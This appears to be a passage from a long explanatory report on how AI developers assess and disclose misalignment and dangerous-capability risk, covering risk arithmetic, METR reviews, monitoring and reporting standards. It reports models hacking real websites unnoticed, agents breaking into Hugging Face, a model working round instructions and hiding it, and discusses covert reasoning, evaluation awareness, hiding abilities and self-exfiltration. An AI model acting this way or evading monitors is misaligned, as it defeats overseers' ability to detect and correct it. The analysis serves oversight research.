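Anthropic had also begun to measure the effect of its models on research. For Opus 4.6, it looked at how staff used Claude Code and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is potentially better evidence than the survey, because finding one essential task that a model can't do, even with better tools, is enough to show that it can't fully automate a job. Anthropic gave no count or examples in the card. METR saw some examples privately, along with other internal data, which meaningfully lowered its estimate of the risk, but not enough to remove the need for outside evidence.

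Such failures are weaker evidence about acceleration. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time and a model makes it twice as fast, the whole job goes only 1.33 times as fast, so a reported gain in one kind of work doesn't speed up overall progress by the same amount. But if a model did 90% of the work almost instantly, and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research could go nearly ten times as fast without full automation.

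Another approach is to look for acceleration in the models themselves. For each new model, Anthropic estimates how much extra computing power the previous one would have needed to match it, and plots the results over time. In February 2026, its best estimate was that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year. It had low confidence in this estimate and described the work as early-stage.

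A doubling of the pace would be hard to recognise quickly. Suppose effective computing power normally grows tenfold in a year. At double the pace, it would grow a hundredfold, but after three months it would have grown only about 3.2-fold instead of 1.8-fold. A single unusually good model could produce a gap of that size, so a developer would need to see the faster growth continue over several releases. By then it might already have been using the models responsible for months. It would also have to separate the effect of AI from that of extra chips or staff. METR suggested tracking research spending and improvements in algorithms as possible earlier signs.

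In July 2026, Anthropic was still using comparisons with earlier models as part of its method. In its card for Claude Opus 5, it introduced the results of its policy evaluations by stating that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. This approach is efficient when the earlier judgement was sound and the new model has no special strength in research. If the earlier judgement was wrong, the mistake carries over to each model compared with it. An outside test, such as METR's of Mythos 5.1, can help prevent this.

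Anthropic covered automated research again in its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in its governance, can request an external review of Anthropic's report but had not done so. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

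### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets different thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is High if its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

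OpenAI's High threshold measures help to existing researchers, so a model could cross it without being able to replace any of them. In this respect, the threshold addresses the gap that METR found in Anthropic's argument. A model could reach the doubling in Anthropic's AI R&D-5 threshold and still be well short of the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI requires for Critical, although the two companies measure progress in different units.

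For GPT-5, OpenAI published scores on tasks such as reproducing code changes made by its own engineers and replicating published AI papers. These tasks are closer to real research than general programming questions, but someone still has to judge what a score implies about how valuable the model would be as an assistant to every researcher. METR had to make a similar judgement when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol against the Critical threshold without a usable time horizon.

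### Does the right answer excuse weak evidence?

METR's agreement with Anthropic counts in the company's favour, because METR had reasons to look for flaws, found several, and still reached the same conclusion from partly separate evidence. An assessment is meant to support a good decision, and delaying a model until the published argument was flawless could have had serious downsides without making anyone safer. thezvi also thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with its existing level of safeguards and that every other developer had a worse system, although he was alarmed that the company had relied on a survey of its employees.

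But much of METR's evidence was unavailable when Anthropic made its decision. METR pointed out that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. That is good evidence about the risk from Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could get it only by releasing the model. METR's agreement in May therefore doesn't show that the evidence Anthropic had in February was strong enough.

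The survey also has to be able to identify a model that is above the threshold. If it would probably have produced no yeses for such a model, its result for Opus 4.6 was almost no evidence that the model was below the threshold, however safe the model turned out to be. Nobody has tested the survey on a model known to be above the threshold, and the 50% cutoff and one-sided follow-ups both made a yes less likely.

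This problem matters more as models improve. A weak method can give the right answer many times in a row while every model is far below the threshold, and then fail on the first one that isn't. In February, Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross AI R&D-4, and thezvi wrote that the process was not on track to give a reliable answer for Opus 5. METR's findings support the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but they also give good reason not to rely on the same kind of survey alone for a more capable model.

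## "Very low" and "low": putting overall risk into words

Anthropic's staff survey was about a single threshold. In its risk reports, the company also uses terms such as "very low" to rate the overall risk that remains after safeguards. Its August 2026 report explains, claim by claim, how the company reached such a rating for misalignment.

Anthropic calls a model's processing misaligned if it could affect the model's output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. This definition excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic worries mostly about indirect harm. A model with wide access inside an organisation might make a later catastrophe more likely by tampering with safety research, planting security flaws or copying its own weights to an outside server.

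### How the argument works

Anthropic defines the risk as the catastrophic harm it expects from misalignment after safeguards have had their effect. It considers three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is bad behaviour that Anthropic has reason to think exists, such as getting round a blocked permission to finish a task. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect the model across a wide range of situations. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular circumstances, which a test might never reproduce. The risk from each kind is

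P × H × U

where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Adding the three products gives the total.

thezvi points out that this is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure the parts. Anthropic mostly can't, so it argues for eight claims instead. The most important is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get round the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false, and it is possible to work out why for each.

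| Anthropic's claim | If models did have strong covert capabilities |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | False |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Weaker, since visible misbehaviour could have a hidden motive |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Fails, since a clean record could mean that the model hid it |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly fails, since a model could wait until nobody would notice |
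| 5. Anthropic would probably mitigate harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Fails, since Anthropic has to notice an attempt first |
| 6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate harm from pervasive misalignment | Fails, since nobody would know there was anything to stop |
| 7. The eight pathways to harm that Anthropic studied are sufficient | Weaker, since the case against each pathway relies partly on detection |
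| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Weaker, since a planted fault would be harder to find |

Anthropic's evidence for the first claim is that its models do badly on tests of covert skills. They struggle to reason without writing their reasoning down, to keep things out of that written reasoning, to disguise their actions, and to misbehave only at chosen moments.

### An invented calculation

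Anthropic doesn't publish values for P, H and U. The numbers below are invented for Heron, with H as the chance of a catastrophe if nothing stopped the misbehaviour.

| Kind of misalignment | P | H | U | Risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.01% | 10% | 1 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 5% | 0.1% | 20% | 1 |

The total is 7 in 100,000. Most of it comes from pervasive misalignment, which Heron almost certainly doesn't have.

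If Heron had strong covert capabilities, clean test results would be much less reassuring. The engineers would then raise P for pervasive misalignment to 2% and U to 90%, which gives a risk of 180 in 100,000. For known misalignment, they would raise U to 50%, which gives 5. For context-dependent misalignment, they would raise P to 10% and U to 80%, which gives 8. The total would be 193 in 100,000, about 28 times as high as before.

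The engineers don't know which total is right. If they think there is a 5% chance that Heron has these capabilities, the expected risk is 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 193, or about 16 in 100,000. More than half of that risk comes from a possibility they consider unlikely.

Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment, which is not one of the three kinds above, as "low". As thezvi notes, a total that includes a low risk can't be very low.

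### Objections to the August argument

thezvi accepts much of Anthropic's case. He thinks that models probably do lack strong covert capabilities for now, and he agrees that "low" is a reasonable rating. But he is sceptical of the evidence, because a model that could hide its abilities might also hide them in the tests that look for them. Anthropic partly concedes this, listing the possibility that it has misjudged covert capabilities among its concerns.

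He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind. The trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or an opportunity to gain a lot. Misbehaviour would then be rare but would happen where it could do the most damage. Raising H for Heron's context-dependent misalignment from 0.1% to 10% would raise the risk from it from 1 in 100,000 to 100 in 100,000. Anthropic says it is less confident in this part of its case than in the part about pervasive misalignment.

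Another dispute is about monitoring. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts to cause catastrophic harm, that many of these would be visible to monitors, and that catching one would let the company stop the rest. If a monitor catches only 10% of attempts, and its chance of catching each one is independent of the others, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. But it may catch none if all 20 fall into the same blind spot.

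thezvi gives a real example of a blind spot. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. Members of Congress complained, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), that the company had not released the relevant logs. The incidents don't show that the models were hiding anything, but they do show that serious misbehaviour can go unnoticed without any hiding.

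Repeated chances to catch a model also don't help if the model can do irreversible damage by succeeding once. Anthropic separately considers two such cases: a model copying itself to outside servers, and a model running unmonitored inside the company for a long time. It argues that it would probably detect and limit both. thezvi isn't convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from escaping, or that the harm would be small if one escaped.

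He rejects outright the claim that Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate pervasive misalignment. U is the share of harm that remains if the misalignment exists undetected. In that case the tests have already failed, so safeguards that rely on similar assumptions may well have failed too. Anthropic makes only a modest claim about mitigation and relies more on such misalignment being unlikely.

thezvi's last major objection is that defences against eight foreseen pathways show little about unforeseen ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He regards most of the damage in that episode as incidental, and thinks that Anthropic's focus on intentional harm could miss such cases. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, contains a partial answer. The company wrote that nobody understands the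 full range of these risks deeply, but that its pathways, together with others that the same safeguards address, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. That is a reasonable aim for a list of pathways, though the OpenAI episode gives some reason to doubt that the list achieves it.

### METR's earlier reviews

METR had already identified hidden reasoning as a weak point in October 2025, when Anthropic published a trial version of this kind of report, focused on Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low, but not fully negligible.

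METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with that conclusion. METR classed its objections as minor, significant or critical, with "critical" reserved for those likely to affect the main conclusion. It had nine minor objections, three significant and none critical. METR had raised 17 minor and six significant objections to an earlier draft, many of which Anthropic addressed before publication.

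METR raised a significant objection to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic had inferred that a model with deceptive motives would reveal them in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might act on such motives without writing about them, particularly if training had penalised it for revealing them. Anthropic initially told METR that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

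METR raised the same problem about evaluation awareness, since a model may be able to recognise a test without writing down its reasoning. It therefore thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how Opus 4 tended to behave and how reliably monitoring would catch it.

METR's remaining significant objection was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR wrote that existing systems might conceivably manage this if a company took no precautions. It still agreed with the overall rating because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given no sign of such behaviour.

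In March 2026, METR reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed with its conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. METR mainly disagreed about whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The tests had missed some mild misbehaviour, which suggested that they might have missed more, and evaluation awareness might have weakened the results.

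METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) relied on similar evidence in its May review of Anthropic's argument about automated research. In the pilot report, by contrast, Anthropic (2025) left out most of what it had learned after releasing Opus 4, so that the argument could also apply to later models.

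### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk changed little in wording until August 2026.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | very low |
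| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model | low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | low |

These ratings don't all cover the same thing, so they aren't repeated measurements of one quantity. Anthropic considered nine pathways to harm in October, eight in February, and six in April, when it looked only at use inside the company because Mythos Preview wasn't generally available. The February threat description in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* includes innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the April description excludes honest mistakes.

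The April rating shows why better behaviour doesn't guarantee lower risk. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also as much more capable and used with more autonomy. If better training halves the probability of misalignment but greater ability triples the harm expected from it, the risk rises by half. Anthropic said the rating applied to both marginal risk (what its models add to the risk from other developers) and absolute risk (the industry-wide level if every developer had similar models and practices).

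Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview wouldn't attempt any of the six pathways. It had seen no sign of a hidden dangerous goal, which could mean that the model had no such goal, had concealed one, or had one that the tests hadn't triggered. Anthropic thought concealment unlikely because the model was poor at keeping secrets and reasoning opaquely. It was less worried about behaviour the tests hadn't triggered because it had also examined real use inside the company. Its monitoring did find that the model had occasionally violated instructions in order to work around obstacles. In fewer than one in 500,000 completions, the model was dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice.

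Anthropic also gives a grade of weak, moderate or strong to the reasons for thinking each pathway is unlikely. These grades changed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in a way that the label "very low" doesn't show.

| Pathway | Model is unlikely to try: Opus 4.6, then Mythos Preview | Monitoring and related safeguards: Opus 4.6, then Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, minor sabotage of safety research | strong, moderate | weak, weak |
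| Targeted sabotage of safety research | moderate, moderate | moderate, moderate |
| Hidden security flaws in code | moderate, moderate | moderate, moderate |
| Poisoned training data | strong, moderate | moderate, weak |
| Copying itself to outside servers | moderate, moderate | moderate, weak |
| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic | moderate, weak | weak, weak |

At least one grade fell on four of the six pathways, and none of these grades rose. On the pathway where the model runs unmonitored, Anthropic added a separate grade of moderate for the claim that the model is unlikely to use that freedom harmfully. Someone who followed only the overall rating would have learned that the risk was higher, but not that the case against several pathways had weakened.

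Because of a clerical error, the executive summary of the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the alignment risk as "low" until 25 June 2026, when Anthropic corrected it to match the "very low" in the detailed section. A reader who compared the uncorrected summary with the August report would have thought that the rating hadn't changed.

In August the rating became "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most press coverage led with this change, but the disclosure in the article's own headline was more serious. Anthropic said in August that its claims still supported a rating of "very low", but that it was choosing "low" as a precaution. In the September card, it attributed the new rating to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

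### Should uncertainty alone raise a rating?

Anthropic defines risk as expected harm, which depends on what the company knows, so risk can rise even when the models stay the same. Suppose Heron's engineers become less sure of their tests and raise their estimate of the chance that Heron has covert capabilities from 5% to 20%. The expected risk then rises from about 16 to 44 in 100,000.

More uncertainty doesn't always raise the risk estimate. If the engineers start with an estimate of 10 in 100,000 and then decide that 5 and 15 are equally likely, the average is still 10. The estimate rises in the example about covert capabilities because the engineers give more weight to a much worse case.

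Anthropic's two August statements are therefore compatible. The risk can be very low if all the claims are true, and low once the company allows for the chance that some are false. thezvi accepts this reasoning and would choose "low" even if he found each claim persuasive.

"Increased uncertainty" only partly describes what the incidents showed. Anthropic had argued that it would probably notice dangerous behaviour in time, then learned that it had missed three cases of its models hacking real targets. This is direct evidence that U may be higher than it had thought. If Anthropic only lacks knowledge, further investigation could justify a return to "very low", but if its monitoring is worse than it believed, it has to improve the monitoring first.

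The September card contains more evidence against the claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks without detection. It called this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The rating stayed at "low". That may be correct, but with so few words in use, the risk could change by a fairly large amount without changing the rating.

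### What the words mean in numbers

Anthropic states these ratings without giving probabilities. One of the few numbers near them is in a footnote to the Mythos Preview update that explains what Anthropic means by a "very large increase" in the likelihood of major harm. Its example is a relative increase of at least 50% in the existing likelihood of a global catastrophe, such as from 2% to 3% or from 10% to 15%. The footnote concerns how much damage the scenarios could do, and it gives no probability that Mythos Preview would cause one.

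Without definitions, even careful readers may treat the two ratings as interchangeable. In the summary of its October 2025 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4 was "low". In the body, it agreed that the risk from internal use was "very low". Ten months later, the difference between the two ratings was the main news about Anthropic's risk report.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, avoids some of this confusion by defining its terms. It uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, "very unlikely" to mean at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" to mean at most 1%. It rates confidence on a separate scale, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

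Definitions help only if readers use them. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked people to put numbers on the probability terms in sentences from IPCC reports. The answers tended to be closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when people could look the definitions up. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought the answers closer to the definitions.

Specialists have the same difficulty. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

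The IPCC's scale wouldn't suit catastrophic AI risk. All of Heron's totals, including the one for the case where it has covert capabilities, are below 1%, so they would all count as "exceptionally unlikely". A useful scale would need to distinguish much smaller probabilities and include the severity of the harm.

Developers can fairly object that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, and that a precise figure would suggest more knowledge than they have. A broad range, such as between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, would reduce that problem. It would also let readers see whether a developer and its reviewers really agree. A separate statement of confidence could show whether a new rating reflected a more dangerous model, weaker evidence, or both.

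### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the pilot report on Opus 4 as an example. The report took six months, ran to 60 pages and required information from hundreds of people. Working on a real deployment also exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

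In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before frontier training runs. This timing makes sense because a safety case finished just before public release comes too late to prevent some of the harm it covers. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and Anthropic wrote in its *Sabotage Risk Report* that it expected a substantial fraction of the risk to come from that use, where models get powerful access first.

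Before training there is no model to test, so developers would have to predict its abilities from earlier models, and they could say little directly about its behaviour. They could make a stronger case for the things they control, such as isolating the training systems, checking that monitors catch planted misbehaviour, and deciding in advance which results would stop the run. They would then need to revise the case as training produced evidence, because predicting that the model will lack covert capabilities can't replace testing for them.

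## What outsiders can check: missing details, reporting standards and evaluators' access

Outsiders can dispute a rating such as "very low" only if they can see how the developer reached it. Suppose Heron's developer publishes only one sentence, saying that Heron scored 57% on the practice break-ins and is therefore below the hacking threshold. A sceptical reader would have almost no basis for challenging that conclusion. This table lists details that would help, and its right-hand column gives invented examples of what they might reveal.

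| Detail | What a reader might discover |
|---|---|
| A sample task | The practice networks are much better defended than most real companies |
| The elicitation | Heron had ten minutes per attempt, and a patient attacker would give it longer |
| A baseline | Professional hackers average 40% on the same networks |
| The result that would have changed the conclusion | The developer chose 60% as its warning line after seeing the score |
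| The reasoning from score to risk | The argument assumes that attackers will use Heron without other tools |

Someone with only the first three details could criticise the score, but would have to guess how the developer got from the score to a safety conclusion.

### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of such details for tests of chemical and biological ability. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and set out 28 criteria in six groups.

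| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | which kind of attack the test concerns, and which scores would rule the ability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | the number of questions, who wrote the answer key, how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | the version tested, the safeguards active, the prompts and tools |
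| Model performance | 3 | average or best scores, their uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | how human experts scored, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | the conclusion, what would have changed it, any disagreements |

A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report counts. Even if a test's designers have published human experts' scores elsewhere, the developer has to repeat them, so that readers have all the evidence in one place. The criterion on model versions covers whether the developer tested the released version and, if not, how much the versions differ in ability. Meeting it would have prevented much of the confusion over OpenAI's o1 card.

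STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could run a badly flawed test, describe it fully and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. They also think a report that falls short on any criterion doesn't give outsiders enough to scrutinise the tests. Taken literally, that seems too strict, because leaving out how the developer recruited its graders does much less damage than leaving out the number of questions.

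STREAM calls for each score to be reported with a confidence interval or another statistical measure of uncertainty, plus the number of times the model took the test. The developer chooses the measure, and measures that could each satisfy this criterion can give very different results. If Heron takes a 48-question test ten times and gets the same 24 questions right each time, an interval based on variation between runs has a width of zero. An interval that treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, as Miller recommended, extends about 14 percentage points on either side of 50%.

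The criteria on interpretation cover uncertainty that statistical intervals don't measure. A developer should state its conclusion about the model's risk and explain how much each piece of evidence contributed to it. It should say which results would have changed that conclusion, and whether it registered them in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. It should predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, and say how long its staff had to consider the results before release. It should also describe any notable uncertainty or disagreement about what the results meant, or state that there was none.

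McCaslin and colleagues use an invented report to illustrate the criterion on disagreement. In it, three of eight safety staff object to the risk level, each for a different reason. An outside panel backs the majority by two votes to one. The company keeps its classification but agrees to monitor the model more closely and retest it sooner. Readers of that report would know that the classification was a close call, which they couldn't tell from the label alone.

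### Three reports against the checklist

Two months later, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so the developers couldn't have followed it. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report independently, and all three researchers then met to settle disagreements. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment. The researchers had helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

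They counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for AI graders. Taking the best example of each criterion from any of the reports, they found that developers had met 16 of the 23 at least partly, including eight in full. The documentation of individual tests met far fewer criteria. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions. The best-documented test met 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

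None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight the lack of example questions, full details of elicitation, and any statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but hadn't said which combination of results would change its overall judgement. OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds before testing, so it could have published them with little extra work.

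The reports also left out different details about the same test. For a virology test from SecureBio, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave experts' scores but no intervals. Google DeepMind's chart of its six chemical and biological tests showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that it was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

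OpenAI's choice of question format concealed an improvement. In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct option per question. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires a model to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. But to interpret the equal scores, a reader would also have needed to know that the format might hide a difference between the models.

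These three reports were among the most detailed available at the time, so other developers were probably disclosing less. But the reports are now more than a year old, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues think that forms for developers to fill in have rarely caught on because they duplicate work. In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), they instead present a system that gathers published results automatically. For each result, the system shows whether readers have the settings needed to reproduce it, how complete the documentation is, who reported it, and whether it is comparable with other results. It also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" comes from a version called MATH-500.

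The system covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the results it assessed, and only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-test combinations. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. These figures cover AI tests in general, so the rates for dangerous-capability tests may differ. They suggest that outsiders seldom repeat a developer's test, and that when they do, the scores often differ. The cards contain only public information, so they can't include a developer's unpublished reasons for considering a score safe.

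### Scores without an argument

The main complaint in Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025) is that developers report that a model performs well on dangerous tasks, then declare it safe without explaining why.

Stein-Perlman's first example is OpenAI's biology testing of o3. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, meaning they couldn't yet. It published results from four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI called it close to saturation. Stein-Perlman thought these results pointed towards a dangerous ability, if anything, and certainly didn't rule one out. OpenAI didn't explain what o3 still lacked, or what score would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

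OpenAI may still have been right. A model that beats experts at written questions can't necessarily guide a novice through months of laboratory work, and the trial by Hong and colleagues later found no significant benefit for novices who used leading models of that period. If OpenAI had argued in 2025 that practical skill was the main obstacle and that its tests didn't measure that skill, critics could have challenged the argument. Because OpenAI didn't make it, they could only point out that the scores looked high.

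Stein-Perlman made similar complaints about the other two companies. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't yet "consistently or completely" help people past the main obstacles to making a weapon, but gave only multiple-choice results and no human comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold and repeatedly noted that it was weaker than Opus 4, but a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. His case was weaker on Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, where he agreed that the scores were low enough to suggest safety and objected only that the company hadn't stated a threshold.

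Stein-Perlman also accused developers of weak elicitation. On one set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's evaluation and 0.51 in an earlier one by METR, though Anthropic cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. Stein-Perlman concluded that models' true abilities are substantially higher than reported. That goes further than his evidence, since he describes his examples as cherry-picked and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples do show that a score means little unless readers know how many attempts the model had.

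### Google's 217 pages on Argon

Sixteen months later, Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon than it had about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It issued a 14-page model card and the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose findings on evaluation awareness were discussed earlier. The report has separate sections on elicitation, on outside testing in each area of misuse, and on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. Critics had asked for information on all of these subjects in 2025.

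thezvi, an experienced reader, welcomed the longer report but still found it frustrating, because he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also found the table of thresholds confusing. Google says in the card that its red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but a reader who doesn't know the thresholds can't learn much from that.

He also accused Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash in some parts of the report and with Gemini 3.1 Pro in others, choosing whichever makes Argon look better. An invented example shows how this works.

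| Test (higher is better) | Older model A | Older model B | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Avoiding flattery | 60 | 50 | 55 |

Heron's developer can truthfully report a five-point improvement on each test if it compares Heron with A on honesty and with B on flattery. A reader would probably not guess that Heron is also five points worse than the other older model on each test. thezvi says the clearest case of this in the Argon report concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. There could be an innocent reason for switching comparisons, such as a lack of comparable results for one of the older models. A table with both older models, and a note wherever a result was missing, would settle the question.

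The main conclusion is also hard to test. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Google writes that it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without safeguards, is "approaching" critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. A model approaching a level is still below it, and "cannot rule out" adds a second hedge, so Argon could be near the critical levels or far below them. A critic who thinks Argon has already passed one has no clear statement to dispute. Despite the vague wording, Google did add safeguards in response to the increase in ability.

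Google disclosed much more about how it tested the model than it did in the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But according to thezvi, Stein-Perlman's objection still applies to many of the individual results. That is one reader's opinion, and grading the report against STREAM would be a fairer way to measure what it leaves out.

### Reasons for leaving details out

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this information. A test question about modifying a virus, or a full account of how testers got round a model's refusals, could help someone who wants to cause harm. Elicitation methods may be valuable to competitors, and thezvi attributes the vagueness of Google's description of its safeguards to trade secrets. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well because they had been trained on the answers.

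Reed and colleagues suggest ways around each problem. A developer can publish a sample question with the name of the virus and other sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI did for a biology test in 2024. Releasing one question is much less likely to spoil a test than releasing all of them. If the elicitation methods are secret, the developer can show them in full to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then publicly confirms that the work followed good practice. Under STREAM, a developer that does this loses no points for leaving the methods out of its report.

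These reasons don't apply equally to everything missing from the 2025 reports. Stating how experts scored, how many runs the model had, or which results would have raised the risk level would give little help to an attacker or a competitor. Developers have a different reason for omitting the last of these, which is that they judge the evidence as a whole and it's hard to list in advance every combination of results that would change their judgement. Reed and colleagues accept this, and propose that a developer publish an indicative set of results that it could revise later with an explanation. Critics could then at least ask why the developer had changed its mind.

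When an outside body confirms a developer's findings, readers have to trust that body instead of the developer, so they need to know how much it saw and whether it was free to object.

### Missing and late reports

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 was about whether a report existed at all. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company had published no model card because it considered the release "experimental", although people could already use the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that Google had promised such reports in commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and again in 2024. Google didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

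Google published a model card on 16 April and updated it on 28 April to mention outside testers, without naming them. Calling a release experimental doesn't reduce what users can do with the model, though it may be a fair warning that the product is unfinished.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card for it the following month. That July, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what developers had disclosed. It credited OpenAI with five tests of AI self-improvement and Anthropic with a 30-page alignment assessment, but several other entries in the table read "None".

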